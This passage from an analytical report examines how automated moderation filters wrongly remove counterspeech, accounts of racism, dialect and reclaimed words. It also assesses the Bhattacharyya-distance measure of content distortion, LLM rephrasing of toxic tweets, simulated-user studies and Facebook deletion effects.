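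Matched pairs test only the words that somebody thought to swap. Google's service had very high false positive rates for text about Muslims, but the swaps showed no large bias against them. The researchers suspect that the service was reacting to related words, such as "Islam". For text about Jewish people, a simple count was enough to reveal the false positives. The service flagged 385 of 400 texts, and 200 of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

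### Replies that quote abuse

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A commenter who writes that Jews are born greedy uses a stereotype, while one who replies that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it only to reject it. A filter that reacts to the phrase they share will flag both comments.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply opposing it. Replies have to identify what they reject, and the longest run of words each reply shared with the statement averaged 3.4 words. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation were either real posts or answers by recruited participants.

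| System | Counterspeech flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-4, taught the distinction | 1.6% | 22% |

The first three rows have wide margins of error, about five percentage points either way for GPT-4's 9%. But the newer models clearly missed less hate than Perspective without flagging more counterspeech.

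The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. It flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 5% of those it had correctly identified as mentions. This is consistent with mistaking mention for use being a cause of the false positives, although some replies may be hard to classify on both questions.

GPT-4's errors on misinformation are especially harmful to constructive comments. It tended to accept replies that denounced a claim with words like "fake" or "lying", and to flag those that calmly explained how an mRNA vaccine works. It also flagged 25% of the replies with quotation marks as misinformation, compared with 10% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest this is because people quote word for word when the language is most severe. The difference was in the same direction for hate speech, but the percentages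 imply that only seven of those replies had quotation marks.

GPT-4's flagging rate also varied with the group under attack. It flagged 12% of the replies that countered hatred of Jews, but only 1% of those that countered hatred of women.

For the last row of the table, Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and worked examples, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and had it reason step by step. The false positive rate on counterspeech fell by 7.3 percentage points, while the share of hateful statements it missed rose by 2.4 points. If both errors are equally bad, the instructions are worth using unless hateful comments outnumber counterspeech by more than about three to one. The ratio may well be higher than that on many sites, where the choice depends on how much worse it is to silence a reply than to leave an attack up. People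 could also exploit the exemption by presenting abuse as a quotation or harassing opponents in the name of counterspeech.

### Accounts of racism

People who describe racism they have experienced often have to repeat what somebody said to them. Their posts are among the clearest cases of useful content, since both C3 and GermEval count personal experience towards constructiveness. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) cites reports that Facebook and Nextdoor removed such posts by Black users, through either automated filtering or moderation. By 2019, users were calling this experience "Facebooking while Black", according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*.

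*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) examines real posts from a neighbourhood-based social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including the newest language models at the time, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism, as did human users. In a follow-up experiment, witnessing this suppression worsened how Black Americans saw the community and their place in it.

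The human flags make this loss harder to detect than the others, because a site counts false positives by comparing the classifier's decisions with human raters' labels. If raters react as the users who flagged these posts did, they will label an account of racism as toxic, and the evaluation will count its removal as correct. A model trained on such labels will also learn to repeat the judgment, and removing the association between group names and toxicity would not fix that.

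The raters' instructions have to address this mistake. Under Dencker and colleagues' codebook, accusing somebody of being hateful is not itself hateful unless the comment also degrades them. Lee and colleagues reframed the platform's guidelines for people who decide what to flag, and this led people across the political spectrum to silence fewer of these posts. The experiment tested people, so a site that uses a language model should test separately whether the new wording changes the model's decisions. It can do so cheaply by running the same posts under both versions of the guidelines.

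### Dialect and reclaimed words

Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that hate speech classifiers are more likely to flag text written in African American English. This can happen because a classifier associates words common in the dialect with toxicity. It can also happen because a rater who doesn't speak the dialect may label an ordinary phrase as hostile, and the classifier then learns from that label.

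Language models have this problem too. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, either stated outright or implied, for example by dialect. This changed some of the hate speech verdicts of four language models, and the share that changed depended on the model's size, the kind of sign and the ethnicity. Verdicts can change in either direction, so an evaluator should count the changes from harmless to hateful separately.

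Reclaimed words are slurs that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves, out of pride or as a sign of friendship. The same text can be harmless or hateful depending on who is speaking and to whom. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs against Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women. Twenty-one members of these communities labelled the posts by saying whether they would report a post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for authors outside the group.

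The community members also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQIA+ people and 0.06, barely better than chance, for the one against Black people. The researchers recruited these annotators through networks for people in AI research and deliberately gave them no training, so other samples might agree more. But in interviews, the annotators said their views of these words came from their own lives, and no labelling guide can remove that kind of disagreement.

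This weakens the most recent audit of reclaimed language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, four moderation systems, and Perspective on the same 300 posts. No system reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. The annotators also agreed least about those posts, so part of the apparent failure must come from the labels. Even a perfect classifier couldn't match every label if another five annotators might have reversed the majority vote.

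The audit's findings about instructions are more robust. Chance and Chang gave the models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. In the systems that accept a written policy, these definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions. Gligorić and colleagues had much better results with instructions about quotation, probably because the text of a reply shows that it rejects the phrase it quotes. A short post with a reclaimed word often contains no evidence about its author, so the filter needs information about the speaker or the forum, which a longer definition can't provide.

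### Swearing at nobody

A comment that calls a bus timetable "a damn mess" insults no one, but a classifier may still flag it as toxic. Swear words often cause false positives, as *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* notes, because they also appear in so much abuse. In *Lost in Moderation*, "crap" was among the five words that contributed most to false positives from Microsoft's classifier on one dataset, and an obscenity was among the top five for Perspective on another.

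Profanity accounted for only 2% to 6% of the errors in the hand review. However, the audit measured errors against labels for hate speech, and a site that removes rude comments may consider some of those removals correct. The site's rule about swearing determines whether removing the timetable comment is an error. If the site allows swearing, its raters need to know that, or they may label the comment toxic and its removal won't be counted as an error.

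A useful test compares three versions of a comment: one without the swear word, one that swears at a timetable, and one that swears at another reader. A good filter should give the second version a toxicity score close to the first's and the third a much higher one.

### The abuse that the same filters miss

Reliance on individual words produces the opposite error as well. ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated collection, contains a sentence that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist but contains no slur and doesn't name a race. *Lost in Moderation* compared both kinds of error on ToxiGen and on Civil Comments, whose hateful comments are longer and more explicit:

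| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 7% | 52% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 6% | 33% or 54% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 1% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 16% | 64% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 39% | 36% |

(The paper prints 33% for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but the accuracy it reports implies about 54%.)

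Perspective would be the best choice on false positives alone, since it flagged about 1% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. Google's service missed very few toxic comments in Civil Comments because it flagged most of the comments, harmless or not.

Words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky" and "health", often helped hateful sentences pass, as did unfamiliar or coded names for a group. The services flagged too many harmless sentences about LGBTQIA+ people and too few implicit attacks on them, so the same people can suffer from both errors. Perspective ranked ToxiGen's sentences fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate but also produced more false positives.

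### How newer models compare

Language models have made the oldest of these problems much smaller. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences generated from templates about 125 groups. Five systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the purely positive sentences an average hate score below 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for Perspective and Mistral's moderation service. These averages aren't false positive rates, because a score of 0.1 usually leads to no action. Some of the high scores also went to praise for white nationalists, which many sites would want to remove.

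The systems disagreed much more about slurs. Fasching and Lelkes put slurs into friendly sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". For racial slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.86 to 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Neither is obviously right, since the sentence both praises and insults people. But a model that gives high scores to any slur will probably also flag victims who repeat what somebody called them, and one that gives low scores whenever the tone is friendly will probably miss insults phrased as compliments. A site that changes provider could therefore lose different comments without changing its rules.

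The seven systems also disagreed about openly hateful sentences. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. OpenAI's moderation service appears to flag a text at a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's at about 0.63. Mistral's general model often refused to score sentences with slurs, so a site that uses such a model needs a rule for comments that get no score.

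A system built for moderation is not necessarily safer. Chance and Chang expected general models to handle reclaimed words better than moderation systems, but found that a system's purpose explained little of how well it did. Changing the definition of hate speech given to a model may not help much either. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* tested two small open models with seven definitions from platform policies, law and theory, and overall performance hardly changed. The models handled explicit hate well under most definitions but still made mistakes where the meaning depended on context.

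Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the exact error rates are out of date, and a site should test the model it plans to use. It shouldn't assume that newer models have solved the problem, because GPT-5.1, which is more recent than any model in these audits, had very low precision in the Twitter evaluation by Tonneau and colleagues.

### Building a test set

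Matched pairs are the quickest way to find out what a filter reacts to. Each pair differs in one feature that should not affect the decision. A site can write its own from real comments, along the lines of these invented ones:

| Feature | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Group name | "My Lutheran neighbour coaches the team." | "My Muslim neighbour coaches the team." |
| Quotation | "You're wrong about immigrants. My parents had two jobs each." | "You say immigrants are lazy. You're wrong. My parents had two jobs each." |
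| Account of racism | "The guard followed me around the shop." | "The guard followed me around the shop because I'm Black." |
| Dialect | "He's always working late." | "He be working late." |
| Reclaimed word | "Proud to march with my fellow queers", author unknown | The same comment, with a note that the author is gay |
| Profanity | "The timetable is a mess." | "The timetable is a damn mess." |

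For reclaimed words, the filter should be at least as lenient when it is given the note. In all other cases, it should treat the version with the feature no more harshly than the version without it. The set also needs hateful counterparts, such as "You say immigrants are lazy. You're right." A filter that ignores everything in a quotation would pass the pairs but fail to flag this comment.

Pairs in which the filter treats both versions alike don't show a bias toward either version, so the analysis uses only the others. Suppose a site tests 200 pairs of comments that differ only in whether they include a quotation. The filter flags only the version with the quotation in 18 pairs and only the version without it in 4. If quotation made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one flagged in each of these 22 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4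 times in 1,000. The quotation raises the share of comments flagged by (18 − 4) ÷ 200, or 7 percentage points.

Written pairs are tidier than real comments, so the site also needs false positive rates for each kind of real comment. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), an audit of five services on seven datasets, compares how often a service wrongly flags text about a group with how often it wrongly flags text unrelated to identity, which is a sensible baseline. If a filter flags 9% of harmless comments about disability and 3% of harmless comments about other subjects, the excess is 6 percentage points. A random sample will contain few comments of each kind, so the site has to search for them, preferably without using the filter's own scores. If the filter wrongly flags 30 of 300 harmless comments of one kind, the 95% confidence interval for its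 false positive rate is about 7% to 14%.

Neither test can reveal a kind of error that nobody expected. To find those, people have to read removed comments, together with the comments they answer, and record whether each is toxic, what kind it is and whether it is constructive. Some decisions will be uncertain. The two reviewers in *Lost in Moderation* practised together on part of the sample and still reached a kappa of only 0.61, and they marked between 9% and 17% of each service's errors as "unsure". A site should include an "unsure" option on its form and have two people read at least some of the same comments.

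A site can use the constructiveness label to decide which errors to fix first. Suppose a site receives 5,000 harmless comments a month that quote abuse and 100,000 other harmless comments. The filter wrongly removes 9% of the first group, or 450, and 1% of the second, or 1,000. If reviewers find that 60% of the comments removed from the first group and 30% of those removed from the second are constructive, the site loses 270 useful comments from the first group and 300 from the second. Comments that quote abuse make up less than 5% of the harmless comments but nearly half of the useful ones wrongly removed. Cutting their false positive rate from 9% to 1.6%, as Gligorić and colleagues did with instructions alone, would save about 220 useful comments a month.

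## Measuring how removal changes a discussion as a whole

Counting lost comments gives each the same weight, whatever its topic. Suppose one filter removes 200 constructive comments spread evenly over a site's topics, and another removes 200 that are all about police violence. Only the second filter changes what people on the site seem to be talking about. Mahyar Habibi, Dirk Hovy and Carlo Schwarz of Bocconi University measure this kind of change in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, a working paper revised in March 2026. They call it content distortion, the change in the distribution of meanings in a body of comments after some are removed.

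### Tweets as points in space

Habibi and colleagues started with about 400 million tweets posted between 2014 and early 2022 by 432,882 Americans, whom other researchers had found by trying random account numbers. They used a classifier to pick out the political tweets, drew a random sample of 5 million, and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They then deleted every tweet that scored above a threshold and compared the rest with the full sample.

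Twitter had already moderated these tweets, and the sample includes only accounts that were still active in 2022, so it excludes accounts that Twitter had suspended. The results therefore describe the effect of filtering on top of Twitter's own.

To compare meanings, the researchers used BERTweet, a language model trained on 850 million English tweets, to turn each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Tweets with similar meanings should get similar numbers even if they share few words, as in the paper's example of "The CEO resigned yesterday" and "The chief executive stepped down last night". Each list can be treated as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so the 5 million tweets form a cloud. The cloud's centre is the average tweet, and its spread reflects how varied the tweets are.

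Simpler measures can miss a change in the cloud. If a filter deleted every tweet on one side of every debate, each topic could keep its share of the discussion, so a count of topics would not reveal the deletion. The average similarity between pairs of tweets also barely changes, because most pairs contain only tweets that the filter kept.

### The Bhattacharyya distance

The paper compares the clouds before and after removal using the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The distance is −ln(overlap), where the overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Identical distributions therefore have a distance of 0.

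For two normal (bell-shaped) distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the standard formula is:

distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ ÷ √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

A covariance matrix describes how widely the points spread in each direction, and Σ is the average of the two matrices. The determinant of a matrix, det, gives the overall size of the cloud of points as a single number. The first term grows as the centre moves, and the second grows as the spread changes.

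The formula printed in the paper is missing the logarithm in the second term. Without it, two identical clouds would have a distance of 0.5, because the fraction in that term would be 1. The paper's appendix gives that distance as zero, and its charts start at zero, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional distribution keeps the same mean while its variance falls from 1 to 0.8. The first term is 0. The average variance is 0.9, so the second term is ½ ln(0.9 ÷ √0.8), or about 0.003. The overlap is still 99.7%. If the variance had stayed at 1, a shift in the mean of 0.16 standard deviations would have produced the same distance.

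This version of the formula assumes that the embeddings are normally distributed. Habibi and colleagues say that a test on 50,000 of them confirms this, but passing such a test only means that it found no departure from normality. If the assumption is wrong, the result still describes how the centre and spread changed but no longer gives the exact overlap.

### How much removal changed

| Tweets removed | Share of all tweets | Distance from the original |
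|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.8 | 3% | About 0.07 |
| The same number at random | 3% | About 0 |
| Four of 67 topics, chosen at random | 6% | About 0.07 |
| The same number, furthest from the centre | 3% | About 0.35 |

Removing the most toxic 3% of tweets distorted content about as much as deleting four topics, which removed twice as many tweets. A program had sorted the tweets into 67 topics, such as taxes, guns and Iran, and the distortion from deleting four is an average over 25 random choices of topics.

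The paper's text gives the distance for both as about 0.7, but its charts show 0.07. A distance of 0.07 means that the distributions before and after removal overlap by 93%, while 0.7 would mean an overlap of about 50%.

The last row is the paper's estimate of the greatest distortion that deleting this many tweets could cause, and removing toxic tweets causes about 20% as much. The true maximum may be higher, because the researchers chose which tweets to delete for this estimate by their straight-line distance from the centre. The Bhattacharyya distance gives more weight to a shift in a direction where tweets vary little than to an equal shift where they vary a lot. Deleting a different set of tweets might therefore distort content more, which would make the 20% too high.

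The topic that lost the largest share of its tweets was insults aimed at political figures, with roughly one in ten scoring above 0.8. Tweets about racism and Donald Trump came next, and tweets about Black Lives Matter also lost an unusually large share. Habibi and colleagues link the racism result to Lee and colleagues' finding that moderation algorithms flag people who describe racism they have experienced. That may be part of the explanation, but the racism topic presumably also includes racist tweets, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Leaving out the insults topic barely changed the distances.

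The change in spread accounts for 96% of the distance, and the shift in the centre for 4%. The determinant also fell, so the cloud became smaller overall. The researchers interpret this as a loss of variety and argue that the filter removes outliers, including positions people seldom express.

The paper's charts suggest that a loss of variety is only part of the change. At a threshold of 0.5, which removes 10% of the tweets, the logarithm of the determinant falls by about 3.5. If that fall were spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, each would lose less than half a percent of its variance, and the distance would be only about 0.001. The distance in the chart is about 0.2, so the change must be very uneven, with the tweets losing much of their variety in some directions and losing little or even gaining some in others. Most of the distance therefore reflects a change in the shape of the cloud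 rather than the net loss of variety.

Toxicity-based removal still distorted content, and random removal still did not, when the researchers used other embedding models, toxicity scores from Detoxify or OpenAI, a sample that included non-political tweets, and German and Italian tweets. The same was true when they gave widely shared tweets more weight. The size of the distance is less consistent across embedding models. The paper calls the results from the other models remarkably similar, but the chart that compares them runs to 0.6, against 0.2 for BERTweet alone. A site that uses this method should compare distances only within one model, and should recalculate the benchmarks in the table for its own comments.

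### Variety and usefulness

Habibi and colleagues say an advantage of the distance is that nobody has to decide which content is worth keeping. But this also means the distance can't distinguish a rare argument from a rare kind of abuse. In the one-dimensional example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.8 whether the missing comments came from a small political movement or from one person who uses unusual slurs.

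Useful comments can also disappear with almost no effect on the distance. Deleting 150,000 of the 5 million tweets at random would remove about 3% of the useful ones, yet the distance would be practically zero. If hundreds of people make the same argument in similar words, removing a few dozen of their comments would also have little effect on the cloud. Those people would still lose their comments, and the share of constructive comments removed would include them.

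The two measures are therefore best used together. A site could remove only the constructive flagged comments, calculate the distance, and then repeat this with the other flagged comments. If removing the constructive ones causes most of the distortion, the filter is narrowing the discussion in a way readers would probably regret. A few hundred human labels wouldn't be enough for this, because a covariance matrix for 768 dimensions contains almost 300,000 separate numbers. The site would need a constructiveness classifier to label all the flagged comments, and a human-labelled sample to check the classifier.

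The researchers accept that some content should be removed, and they don't present the distance as a measure of free speech. They argue for using it because platforms already measure toxicity and will neglect any harm that nobody measures. They also point out, correctly, that even a crude insult to a politician expresses an opinion. But a site can reasonably care more about losing a comment that gives a reason than about losing one of many tweets that call a senator a moron.

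### Replacing toxic tweets with polite versions

The distortion from removing toxic tweets might come entirely from removing toxic wording, which would be no loss. To test this, Habibi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to rephrase every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5. They instructed the model to make each tweet less toxic while changing its wording, content, style and tone as little as possible. The average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

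Replacing the toxic tweets with these versions distorted content less than removing them. The gap was small for the most toxic tweets and widened as the threshold fell. The researchers reason that if toxic wording explained all of the distortion, replacement and removal would distort content equally. They conclude that removal also takes away content that could have been saved.

The first step of this argument is sound, but the test doesn't fully support the conclusion. The model changed each tweet as little as possible, so each new version landed close to the original and the cloud of points kept its shape. That would happen even with tweets that had nothing worth saving. If "You're a moron, Senator" becomes "You're mistaken, Senator", the tweet keeps its subject and length, so replacing it distorts content less than deleting it, even though it never contained an argument.

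The paper's other evidence that meaning survived is an average similarity of 0.97 between the originals and the new versions, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. But any two political tweets in the sample already have an average similarity of about 0.70, so the useful part of the scale is short. A sentence can also keep nearly all of its words and lose its point. Some of the paper's own examples do:

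| Original tweet | Rephrased tweet | What happened to the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the choice of more than 60 million voters racist and hateful, then swears at them | Keeps the criticism and ends "I strongly disagree with you" | Most of it survives |
| Accuses Muhammad of rape, murder and child abuse | Says that he "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones" | The accusation is gone |
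| Thanks the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" to Jews, then curses Jews | Keeps the thanks and ends "I have strong feelings about this topic" | The open hatred is gone, but the mockery stays |
| Proposes putting gay people, Black people, Mexicans and others on an island | Makes the same proposal with politer names for the groups | The intolerance survives |

The rewritten tweet about Muhammad loses its original claim, and its author would hardly recognise it. The one about the island keeps a claim that many sites would want to remove, but in language that a filter is less likely to catch. Because Perspective often misses hate that contains no slurs, part of the fall from 0.71 to 0.26 may reflect hostility that the classifier can no longer detect.

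The benefit of rephrasing over removal also depended on the topic. For each topic, the researchers divided the distortion from removal by the distortion from rephrasing, at a threshold of 0.8. The ratios ranged from roughly 0.8 to 1.6. A ratio below 1 means that rephrasing distorted the topic more than removal did. Rephrasing changed tweets about education and voting very little. It distorted tweets about racism and the police most, and these are among the topics where a site has most reason to worry about losing useful comments.

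Habibi and colleagues concede much of this. They present rephrasing as a way to reduce the conflict between civility and variety, not to end it. They consider it unsuitable for threats and defamation, and warn that users may find it manipulative. The test does show that toxic tweets differ from others in more than their toxic words. To judge whether these other differences are worth keeping, people would need to compare the original tweets with the rephrased versions, and the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

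### Taking toxicity out of the embeddings

The researchers ran a second check on whether the distance only reflects toxic wording. They calculated how the embeddings of highly toxic tweets differed from those of their rephrased versions, found the ten main directions of that difference, and removed those directions from every embedding. When measured with the adjusted embeddings, the distortion from deleting the toxic tweets was somewhat smaller but still substantial.

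This is better evidence than the rephrasing test because it doesn't depend on keeping any tweets in place. It strongly suggests that toxic tweets differ from others in more than their rude words. But the ten directions come from the changes GPT-4o-mini made, so they leave out any hostility the model failed to remove, such as the proposal about the island.

A variant of the test is weaker than it looks. The researchers divided the tweets into 1,000 groups by toxicity score and subtracted each group's average from its embeddings. The resulting embeddings are uncorrelated with toxicity, but their spread can still depend on it. Suppose the non-toxic tweets have values of −1 and 1 in some dimension, and the toxic ones have values of −2 and 2. Both groups average 0, so there is no correlation to remove, but deleting the toxic tweets still reduces the variance. Since 96% of the original distance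 came from changes in spread, subtracting averages could not have removed much of it.

### Letting users react

All of these calculations assume that people's behaviour stays the same. But someone whose comment is removed may become more polite or stop posting, and others may join in once the insults are gone. Habibi and colleagues deliberately leave out such reactions. They predict that the rephrased tweets would have received slightly more likes and retweets than the originals, but they trained their models on tweets that people had written themselves. Readers might respond differently to a tweet if they knew a platform had rewritten it.

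Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, replaced the users with a language model. They gave it 30 profiles, with ages, incomes, politics and personalities drawn from real survey and Reddit data, and had each simulated user post or reply 50 times. They repeated every run with the same users, topics and random choices but added moderation, so any difference between the two runs comes from the moderation.

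The paper's strictest policy banned users when they made a second post with a toxicity score above 0.6. It cut the feed's total toxicity by about half and its number of posts by 45%. Deleting 45% of posts at random would have cut total toxicity by about 45%, so the average remaining post was only about a tenth less toxic than before. The paper reports a "healthy" fraction of 0.27 among the lost posts. If that means 27% of all posts, which fits the paper's other figures best, then 60% of the lost posts had scored below the threshold.

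These posts disappeared because a ban prevents everything a user would have written later, harmless or not. It also prevents other people's replies to those posts. The simulation probably exaggerates this second effect, because a simulated user who would have answered a missing post stays silent for that turn, while a person might have commented on something else. Losing replies this way is still realistic, and a count of removed comments misses it because replies that were never written can't be labeled.

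Milder policies removed far fewer posts. Banning users only after more than eight violations removed 4% of the posts and reduced toxicity by about 4% to 7%. Warning messages removed none, and their effect on toxicity was small and inconsistent.

Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 users over 100 time steps in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*. The simulated posts have no text, only numbers for harmfulness and engagement. Moderators can ignore a post, warn its author, make the post less visible, remove it or ban the author. The simplest policies follow a fixed rule, and another only raises or lowers its removal threshold as overall harmfulness changes. Two others base each step's actions on how far the platform is from its targets for harmfulness, activity and engagement. One relies mainly on predictions of each action's later effects, and the other on how far the platform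 has been from its targets and for how long.

| Policy | Actions per run | Activity below unmoderated level | Engagement below unmoderated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every post above 0.7 | 40,882 | 58% | 55% |
| Match the action to the post's severity | 46,819 | 39% | 40% |
| Feedback, mainly by prediction | 71,566 | 19% | 20% |
| Feedback, mainly by size of the gap | 55,516 | 16% | 17% |

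The percentages are the square roots of the squared deviations reported in the paper. All four policies met or nearly met the target for harmfulness. The two feedback policies intervened more often than the others, but mostly with milder actions, and they kept far more of the activity.

Much of this result follows from the researchers' assumptions. They assumed that each removal makes a user about 20% less active, on average, and that the effect never wears off, so a user who loses several posts becomes almost inactive. Field studies informed the sizes of these effects, but not the assumption that they are permanent and add up. The researchers also gave the two feedback policies the average effect of every action in advance, and scored them on the targets they were built to meet. The removal rule doesn't take activity into account, so it predictably preserves less of it.

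The simulation contains no text, so it can't measure content distortion or show whether the lost posts were useful. But the method allows other targets, which could include the share of surviving posts that are constructive. Tessa and colleagues also let the moderator weight each target separately, and somebody has to choose these weights, as with the weight *w* in the decision rule for single comments.

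### What simulated users can show

Language models don't imitate people closely enough to make the sizes of these effects reliable. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo et al., 2025) built agents to imitate 1,186 real users of X and had them answer the same tweets those users had answered. Agents that saw a user's past tweets matched the user's politics better than agents that had only a political label, but they also became more toxic and more partisan. When one model imitated politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. A filter tested on such agents would remove more posts than it would from real users, and the posts would be exaggerated versions of what the users would have written.

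Fidone and colleagues checked that toxicity was related to personality in their simulation roughly as it is among Reddit users. They didn't check whether real people react to bans and warnings as the simulated users did, and about 7% of the simulated posts were unusable. Toxic posts in the simulation tended to attract toxic replies, so removing them made other users more polite. That may not happen on a real platform. In two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, filtering offensive content changed its visibility but not users' behaviour (*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, 2026).

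Simulations have done better on an easier question, how to get people to pay more attention to news. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested ways to do this on 13,835 simulated users in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. Only one method, adding news posts to the feed, had a comparable human experiment. The simulated users changed in the same direction as the people in that experiment, and by a similar amount relative to how much news was added. However, the two studies measured attention differently, and neither involved removing anything. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

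For a site choosing a filter, a simulation is most useful for identifying possible side effects, such as the replies that disappear along with a banned user. It can also show which assumptions a policy depends on. For example, if the removal rule in the study by Tessa and colleagues did much better when users recovered from a removal after a week, the site would need to measure how long its own users stay away.

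Some questions about removal can be answered without simulated users. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) asked 16,221 Americans which comments they would remove, and then simulated only the make-up of the group that decides. A site could likewise have a varied group of readers judge each of its flagged comments, calculate which comments different groups of judges would remove, and measure the content distortion in each case.

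## Weighing the costs to users of removing and of leaving comments

In their simulation, Tessa and colleagues assumed that the effect of a removal on the comment's author never wears off. Data from real platforms suggest that it often does. A removal also affects readers who would have seen the comment, anyone it insults, and people who avoid a discussion because of how others talk in it. Some of these people benefit from a removal that leaves others worse off.

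### Authors of removed comments

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is the largest study of how deleting comments affects the people who wrote them. It covers 412 million public comments that US adults posted on Facebook in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for how likely it was to break Facebook's rule against violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments from the default view if they scored above one threshold, and deleted them and warned the commenters if they scored above a higher one. Commenters who had a comment deleted and also had a recent violation could not post for a day.

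A comment just above a threshold is much like one just below it, so if their authors behave differently afterwards, Facebook's action is the likely reason. However, Facebook also deleted some comments below the threshold, for example after user reports, and spared some above it. The researchers corrected for this:

effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold ÷ jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

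Suppose the chance of deletion rises by 50 percentage points at the threshold, and users whose comments score just above it write two fewer comments afterwards than users whose comments score just below it. The estimated effect of a deletion is then four fewer comments.

The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals. The first four rows are for authors without a recent violation. Short threads are those with at most 20 comments before the action.

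| Outcome | Effect of deletion | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Author's comments and posts, next 7 days | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.57 (−1.41 to 0.27) |
| Author's comments and posts, next 28 days | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.35 (−6.11 to 5.41) |
| Author's comments later hidden or deleted, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| Author's comments later hidden or deleted, 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
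| Later comments in a short thread | −13.16 (−21.23 to −5.10) | 0.72 (−1.93 to 3.36) |
| Later comments hidden or deleted in a short thread | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |

Users whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold wrote about 13 comments and posts in the following week. Compared with them, users who had a comment deleted were roughly a third less active and had half as many later comments hidden or deleted by Facebook. Over four weeks, the estimated loss of activity was only two comments, but the reduction in rule-breaking remained. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deters people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The conclusion about commenting is less certain, because the interval around the four-week estimate includes a loss of ten comments.

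The effect on threads is more worrying for useful content. In short threads, a deletion led to about 13 fewer later comments, of which Facebook would have hidden or deleted only about one. More than half of the 13 would have come from people other than the deleted comment's author. The researchers see the drop in rule-breaking as a sign that deletion stops conversations from derailing, and some of the lost comments may have been part of a quarrel not worth keeping. Others may have been answers to an argument in the deleted comment. The study doesn't measure how many were useful.

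Hiding had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. One possible reason is that the hidden comments were milder, since Facebook's threshold for hiding was lower than its threshold for deletion. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* suggests a simpler reason, which is that Facebook told commenters about deletions but not about hiding, and people who don't know their comment broke a rule have no reason to change. The Facebook data can't separate the effect of deletion from that of the warning, because commenters always got both.

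According to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, a 2019 study of Reddit by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that explaining removals reduced later rule-breaking. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, cite research by Jhaver and colleagues from the same year as evidence that removal can also provoke a backlash. Both reactions are plausible, because someone can understand a rule and still resent how a site applied it.

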